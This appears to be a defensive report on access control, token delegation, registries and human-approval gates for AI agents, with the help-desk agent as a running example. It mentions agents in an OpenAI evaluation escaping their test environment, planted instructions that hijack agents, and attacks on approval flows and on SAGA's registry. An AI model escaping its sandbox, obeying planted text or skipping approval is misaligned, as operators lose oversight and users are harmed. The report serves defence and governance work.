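AGNTCY calls its approach task-based access control, but the current version restricts agents by tool rather than by task. An administrator writes rules that list which tools an agent may call and whether a person must approve the call. The software checks these rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect on the next call, before the agent's token expires. The rules define A in the calculation above but not T, because they stay the same whatever the agent is working on.

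The check currently happens when an agent calls a tool through MCP, because that request contains the tool's name. An A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from ordinary text. A rule therefore has no skill name to match when the help-desk agent contacts the mailbox agent.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation and the resources it expects the work to involve. The mailbox agent could then reject any work outside that declaration. The declaration may narrow the caller's existing rights but not add to them, because otherwise a hostile agent could gain a right just by declaring it.

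The rest of the proposal ties each approval to a single task. Suppose the company requires approval for forwarding mail, and Ana has also asked for mail to be forwarded. The approval question would go back to Ana through A2A's pause, and she would see the specific action next to her original request. AGNTCY's existing approval feature sends its notification to a registered device, which avoids the mistake in ServiceNow's supervised mode.

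If Ana approved, the authorization server would issue a token for that one action. AGNTCY's sample token lists an employee, two agents, the A2A task number, one permitted action and the service it applies to. It is bound to a key and has an expiry time. AGNTCY does not issue these tokens yet, and it still has to build the extension for declaring operations and the link between its approval rules and A2A's pause.

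Even the finished version could not enforce Ana's goal as she expressed it. A server can check whether a token permits changing one address, but it cannot check a command against a sentence such as "sort out my email". AGNTCY accepts this limit and treats the goal as information for the person who approves.

AGNTCY overstates the case for tying authority to the task instead of the agent. It cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, and it attributes the incident to authority tied to the agent. But the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which required no token, so narrower tokens would not have blocked that route.

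### Which standards are ready

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops these standards, has completed the basic mechanism but not the parts specific to agents. Token exchange is a published Proposed Standard. By June 2026, the IETF had also approved a document on carrying identity and rights between organisations' systems, and it was awaiting publication, according to an implementer's report, *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

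Transaction Tokens are at an earlier stage of standardisation. They preserve the identities of the user and the calling program, along with the authorization details, through a chain of calls inside one organisation. IETF (2026) asked its working group for final comments by 10 April, and the implementer's report still listed the draft at that stage in June.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents*, by Raut of Amazon (2026), proposes an extension that adds the agent to these tokens, using the same actor and subject fields as in Ana's example. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to name the acting agent across different kinds of token. Both were still individual drafts in spring 2026, meaning the IETF had not adopted them.

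A company can already use token exchange among its own agents. Delegation chains that cross several organisations are harder to handle. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace a request back to the person who made it. Lotfi and Karim add that a company cannot assume its partner uses the existing building blocks.

### SAGA and its central registry

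Most of these designs lack measurements, but in *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built a complete system for agents on personal devices and measured its overhead.

A central registry, the Provider, stores each agent's owner, address, certificate and contact policy. An agent's policy lists which other agents may contact it and how many one-time keys each may receive. When the help-desk agent needs to contact the mailbox agent, the registry checks the mailbox agent's policy and issues one key. The two agents use this key to derive a shared secret, and the mailbox agent issues an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. They communicate directly until the token reaches either limit. A stolen token will not work from another agent, because it is tied to the help-desk agent's own key.

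For m requests with a limit of Q requests per token, the added time is:

added time = (round trip to the registry + 7 milliseconds of cryptography) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up

If each token covers ten requests, an agent must contact the registry ten times to make 100 requests. Raising the limit to 50 reduces that to two, which saves time but lets a hijacked agent make more requests before its next check.

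SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task with the two agents in Asia and Europe, the registry in the western United States and ten requests per token. That was under 0.6 per cent of the time for even the fastest task, an expense report that took about 28 seconds. Faster models make the share larger. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) used newer models and a different layout. There, SAGA added 0.323 seconds, or 3.6 per cent, to a scheduling task of about nine seconds, which is still a small delay for most office work.

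Syros and colleagues also tested eight kinds of hostile agent. SAGA blocked seven, including those with an expired token, another agent's token or no permission to make contact. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until it reached the token's limits.

All this assumes that the registry can be trusted. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks from a compromised registry. It could register users without checking that they were real people, hand out extra one-time keys, or report an agent as revoked while leaving it active. An ordinary authorization server poses a similar risk, since someone who controls it can issue a token in any employee's name.

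Laws and colleagues tried three remedies. The strongest requires several copies of the registry to agree on every operation, so one corrupted copy cannot change the outcome, but the system handled only about 1 per cent of the original number of requests. Monitoring, which compares the registry's traffic with the changes in its database, kept about 95 per cent of the original speed. Auditing, in which users send test requests with known correct answers, such as trying to contact an agent they have just revoked, kept about 85 per cent.

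Monitoring and auditing detect an attack only after it has begun. In the auditing experiment, three useful checks ran every 15 seconds against a registry that corrupted 30 per cent of requests. The paper's formula gives an average detection time of about 23 seconds, which would rise to about 83 minutes if the registry corrupted only one request in a thousand. An attacker who interfered only with one company's agents could also escape everyone else's audits, because the test requests in those audits would still get correct answers.

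### When a hijacked agent stays within its rights

Identity and narrow rights reduce what a hijacked agent can do, but in every design here, one with a valid token can still misuse the rights that remain.

A support agent may need to read a customer's record and email the customer an answer. *Bounded Agents* points out that a token permitting an agent to read documents and send email does not forbid combining the two to send confidential text to an outsider. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that no system can prevent every such leak if it checks only permissions and not the content or amount of data. If the agent may write to an address that an outsider can read, such a system can fail to distinguish a proper answer from a stolen record.

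*DelegateGuard* nevertheless defends narrow delegation, because such delegation can stop an agent from sending data to unapproved destinations, increasing its own rights or using a grant after the user has withdrawn it. For the leaks that remain, the paper recommends adding content checks. An agent's rights could also depend on its earlier actions, so that it loses the right to email outsiders once it has read a confidential file. According to *Bounded Agents*, the established token standards do not provide this. Lotfi and Karim want such checks to cover the whole task, since a series of permitted actions can add up to a violation.

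### When the user's identity is false

The calculation of effective rights also works only if the system has correctly identified the user. In the BodySnatcher attack, a correct calculation would still have allowed the new administrator account, because U and A both covered it and T would have been whatever the attacker requested.

Token exchange starts with a token from the user's own login, so an attacker who has only the user's email address cannot begin it. It would have blocked BodySnatcher if ServiceNow had used it on every route to its agents. It would not stop an attacker who had stolen Ana's session or tricked her into approving a login, because the authorization server would then issue genuine tokens in her name. SAGA does not address this problem because it assumes that attackers cannot impersonate users.

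The limits on the agent and the task still apply to a false user if the company set them independently. This is a good reason to keep A narrow even if the company trusts its logins.

### When narrow rights stop useful work

Narrow rights can also make an agent fail at legitimate tasks. The mailbox agent might find halfway through a task that Ana's old address belongs to a shared mailing list, which the agent has no right to edit. If this happens often, the developer may permanently give the agent broad rights, which would undo the protection.

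*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) offers some evidence that this is avoidable. In its case study, a main agent had to use satellite images, survey data and legal documents to judge a reported boundary change, and it divided the work among specialist agents. A model trained to assign rights gave each specialist fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. The paper presents this as a representative case, but it is only one. Because a language model chooses the rights, a company would also still need fixed upper limits on them in case an attacker influenced that choice.

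SAGA's agents also completed all their tasks, but this provides little evidence of how narrow rights affect task completion, because SAGA controls which agents may contact one another and how often, not which tools they may use.

Another reply is that an agent can start with narrow rights and gain more when it needs them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes letting a user or reviewer approve such an extension. For example, Ana could let the mailbox agent edit the mailing list once, if she has the right to edit it herself. This works when the agent only occasionally needs extra rights, but a task that needs ten approvals loses much of the benefit of automation, and nobody may be available to approve requests during an overnight job.

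Developers could settle more of this argument by gradually restricting an agent's rights and recording which legitimate tasks fail and which attacks still succeed. *MasDrift* calls for this kind of test, which measures completed tasks together with unauthorised actions and excessive disclosure.

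## Approval, ownership and retirement of agents: what governance proposals require

A company that gives its agents separate accounts and short-lived tokens still needs a person to decide when the help-desk agent is ready for real users, check later whether it still needs its access rights, and remove those rights when the company stops using it. Government agencies published advice on these decisions in 2026, but it covers introducing agents in much more detail than retiring them.

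### The main texts and their force

The most detailed text is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners. Two of the American partners announced it, NSA (2026) on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. Its recommendations create no legal duty by themselves.

Another partner, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), followed the joint guidance with two shorter posts. The first, from May, summarises it and stresses who is accountable for an agent. New Business reprinted the post in full. The second appeared on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace.

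NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February, asks questions and sets no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, but NIST has not yet published the project description. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help much with the attacks described here.

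NIST also plans "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for particular uses. One would cover single agents and another would cover systems of several agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft for either. The title follows an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

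OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which has a 2026 edition and is also voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as further reading and recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. A company still has to appoint a reviewer, who can use the list of risks to decide what to test.

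### From registration to retirement

The three bodies of work differ in what they ask of an organisation at each stage of an agent's life:

| Stage | Joint guidance | NCSC's two posts | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A registry, compared periodically with the agents actually running | A unique identity for each agent | Asks what an agent's identity record should contain |
| Owner | Policies that define risk ownership and legal accountability | Named people, chosen before the agent connects to real systems | Asks how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization |
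| Approval before production | Threat modelling, sandbox tests and gradual release | A small pilot, with "red lines" the agent must not cross | No procedure |
| Outside reach | Penetration tests and identity checks on callers | Network access closed by default | Leaves untrusted external agents for later |
| Review of rights | Regular audits of changes in rights | Regular reassessment of the agent's autonomy | Asks whether rules can change with the agent's context |
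| Monitoring | Records of tool use, decisions and internal steps | Logs that nobody can alter, where possible | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof |
| Shut-off | Ways to interrupt a task, and a tested plan for a compromised agent | An immediate halt, including network access | Asks how to revoke an agent's keys |
| Retirement | No separate stage | Temporary access that ends with the task | Considers a standard for removing accounts across systems |

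The joint guidance tells organisations to refuse access to any agent or key that is not in the registry, which gives developers a reason to register their agents. But this rule cannot catch a prototype that runs on its developer's own key. To find such agents, a company would have to look for unusual use of employees' keys, such as thousands of requests at night. *When AI goes rogue*, advice from the consultancy Forvis Mazars, lists what each registry entry should record, including the agent's purpose, owner, data access, connections and permissions.

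In its May post, the NCSC says a company should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. A help desk can easily neglect this condition, because the manager who could stop the agent may also have to meet a target for closed tickets.

None of the texts sets an interval for reviewing an agent's rights. A yearly review would suit a stable agent but would come too late for one that gained a new tool in the second month. The company in the joint guidance checked its procurement agent's permissions only at the first deployment, even though other agents came to rely on it afterwards. A company can avoid this problem by also requiring a review whenever an agent receives a new tool, a new source of text or a new caller.

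Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the August advice calls for emergency controls that stop the agent's program, quickly restrict network access and cut the agent off from its model. If the agent has been hijacked, the company must also cancel its credentials. Switching off Drift alone would not have stopped the thieves, because they were using its tokens from their own computers.

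The advice is weakest on retirement. The joint guidance has chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on ending their use. Its appendix recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which would reduce the problem, but the agent's account and the ways to start it would remain. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard that lets a company create and remove accounts in many systems at once, provided those systems support it.

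To retire the help-desk agent safely, its owner would first disable everything that can start it, including scheduled jobs and the address that partners call. The owner would then cancel its credentials in each system, ask partners to delete theirs, and remove stored copies of its keys. The owner should delete the registry entry last, since it is the best list of what to cancel. Companies already do something similar when an employee leaves, but an agent has no departure date to trigger the process. An expiry date in the registry could trigger it, so that an agent loses its access unless its owner renews it.

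### An approval gate for the help-desk agent

Suppose the help-desk agent has served one department as a prototype for three months. The payroll provider now wants its own agent to report employees' new surnames so the help-desk agent can update their logins. The prototype still uses its developer's key, and its address has accepted requests without a login since early in testing.

The guidance contains no complete list of conditions for release. The NCSC's May post comes closest when it warns that an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Combined with the failures in the documented cases, this suggests the following checks:

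| Check | Evidence the reviewer asks for | Finding that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A named owner and a deputy who can both stop the agent | Nobody accepts the role |
| Identity | A registry entry and an account used only by this agent | The agent runs on a person's key or a shared key |
| Routes in | Attempts to reach the agent from outside by every interface | Any route starts the agent without proof of who is calling |
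| Rights | A list of what each tool can read and change | The provider's agent can cause a change unrelated to surnames |
| Hostile text | Planted instructions in tickets and in the provider's messages | An instruction leads to a disclosure or change outside the task |
| Human approval | A trial run of a risky action | The person or agent making the request can answer the approval question |
| Shut-off | A timed drill | An old credential still works after the agreed time |

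This prototype would fail at least the checks on identity and on routes into the agent. It would probably also fail the check on rights, since an agent that can reset any password has far more power than it needs to change surnames. The company could instead connect the provider's agent to a separate agent whose only tool proposes a new surname for an existing employee. The developer can, however, fix clumsily worded answers after release.

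To check whether outsiders can reach the agent, a tester outside the company's network should call it with no credential, with an expired one, and with the provider's valid one while requesting things the provider is not allowed to have. The tester also has to try older interfaces that lead to the same agent, because ServiceNow's login requirement protected only one of two routes. If the company turns emails to its support address into tickets, the tester should also send an email there.

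An agent that passes the test with hostile text may still be vulnerable. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker would also adapt to each failure. The reviewer should therefore consider what would happen if the model followed a planted instruction, and block the release if that outcome is unacceptable, even when every test instruction has failed.

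The developer shouldn't make the decision alone, because they have the most to gain from a quick release. Whoever manages the account directory can judge whether the agent's rights are justified, and the security team can run the tests. The agent's owner then accepts the remaining risk. In a small company, one person may have several of these duties, but someone other than the developer should still have to agree.

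The joint guidance recommends releasing approved agents gradually, with more access and autonomy as experience grows. The help-desk agent could start with invented employee records, then propose real changes for staff to carry out, and only later make those changes itself. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch, before letting agents work at night or at weekends.

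### Who approves a risky action

Once an agent is running, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Their examples include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out.

The same agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker who had persuaded the model to reset a password could also persuade it that the reset needed no approval. At the help desk, fixed code outside the model would hold the list of risky commands and block each one until it was approved.

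Who should approve a request depends on what might be wrong with it. If the company doubts that a user asked for a new password, that user can confirm the request on a phone registered beforehand. When an agent tries to create an administrator account, the company must also decide whether anyone should have that power. A second administrator should make that decision, because an attacker who had taken over the first administrator's account would approve the request.

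Software can keep requesters from approving their own requests of this second kind. It takes the list of people with authority over the action, removes the requester and everyone else in the chain of delegation, and sends the request to someone still on the list. This would have helped even against BodySnatcher, where the platform mistook the attacker for an administrator. The software would have excluded that administrator and sent the request to a colleague, who could have refused it or called the administrator to check.

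The agent must not be able to change the list of approvers or their contact details. A help-desk agent often has the right to update employees' phone numbers. If approval requests go to those numbers, an attacker can have the agent replace the finance director's number with the attacker's own, then approve a password reset from that phone. The company can prevent this by keeping approvers' details in a separate system, or by asking for confirmation at the old number before accepting a new one.

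The content of an approval request matters as much as the channel. Fixed software should write the request from the actual command, because a hijacked model could describe a dangerous action as harmless. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, told NIST that a request for extra rights must be understandable out of context. In AppOmni's ticket test, the request would have had to warn the administrator that the author of INC0000002 could not open the ticket the text came from.

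An approval should also cover only the command the person saw. If the agent later changes the account or destination, the software has to request a new approval. If nobody answers, the command should not run. This is consistent with the joint guidance, which advises that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain.

Another agent could approve the action, which would be faster. SpruceID allows for this, and the joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, plus a person for high-stakes ones. The benefit is doubtful if the approving agents use the same model and read the same ticket, since an instruction that fooled the first agent may fool the others. A second agent would be more useful if it received only the proposed command and the company's rules, without the stranger's text.

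### Delay and approval fatigue

Every approval takes staff time and makes someone wait. If the help-desk agent handles 400 requests a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all of them would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, while requiring approval for only the riskiest 5 per cent would take ten minutes.

People who see long lists of harmless requests also learn to approve them without reading. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a person who reviews 400 a day will see an attack about once every 25 working days, and by then approving will have become a habit. The joint guidance gives no figures for how much delay approval adds or how often approvers catch a bad request, so a company has to estimate the trade-off between the two.

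A simple calculation helps. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, d the share of malicious requests that the approver refuses, L the loss from one that gets through, and c the cost of one approval, including the delay. Approval is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > c

If, for illustration, p is one in 10,000, d is one half and c is $1, approval pays only if a successful attack would cost more than $20,000. That might justify approval for a new administrator account but not for moving a ticket to another queue. If fatigue reduces d to one in ten, the threshold rises to $100,000. Adding approvals for minor actions can cause this fatigue and make approvals for important actions less effective. A company can measure d by occasionally sending approvers a harmless test request that they should refuse.

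Turner explains that the NCSC distinguishes between agents whose actions people approve in advance, agents that people monitor and can stop or correct, and agents that run without human review. Monitoring may be enough when the company can undo a mistake. For example, if the agent changes Ana's displayed name, the system can notify her and let her reverse it. But nobody can reverse the disclosure of a salary list, so a person has to approve it first.

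If an agent works overnight, the company can hold risky actions until morning, pay someone to be on call to approve them, or exclude them from the agent's job. Waiting is usually acceptable for a surname change but less so for an employee locked out during a night shift, so a company with many night-shift employees will probably need staff on call.

### Evidence that these measures reduce incidents

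Most of this advice rests on expert judgement. The joint guidance reports no comparison between organisations that follow it and those that don't. It acknowledges that current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions, and that these gaps make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. The NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence grows.

One incident provides some evidence that human review helps. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), reports that human review was critical to limiting the damage when something went wrong during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. This supports the view that a person can stop an agent in time, but it offers little evidence of how often a busy help-desk employee would do so, since people who run a test may watch more closely.

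The attacks described earlier provide indirect evidence about particular controls. Okta's limit on network addresses stopped real attempts to use a stolen token, while ServiceNow's confirmation step did not stop Costello. But these attacks don't show whether registries, named owners or retirement procedures prevent hijacking. A large company could learn more by introducing these measures in some departments before others and comparing the number of open triggers, unused agents and unrevoked keys. These weaknesses are common enough to count, whereas successful hijackings may be too rare or too well hidden.

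### Are existing access rules enough?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners prefer existing security frameworks because agents are IT systems and face many of the same threats. NIST similarly argues, in its post on the comments it received, that many of the identity problems have troubled companies for decades. The documented failures strongly support this view, because security staff knew long before AI agents not to ship the same password to every customer, leave a database endpoint without a login or give a bot more access than its task required.

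Others think agents need rules of their own. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request for information and finds a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. The filers it names in this context include Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare. Several of them sell identity or network services and could profit from a new category of product, but the joint guidance itself acknowledges that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents.

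Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, each of which the user may be allowed to see separately. Organizations cannot answer either question with an ordinary access review, which goes through a list of accounts and rights.

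Such a review could also have missed the problem at adk-python. Reviewers would have found a sorting agent with three modest tools and might have questioned the bot's collaborator status, but they would not normally have asked whose text the agent reads or which other programs its comments can start. A company can add those two questions to its existing access reviews without setting up a separate programme for agents.
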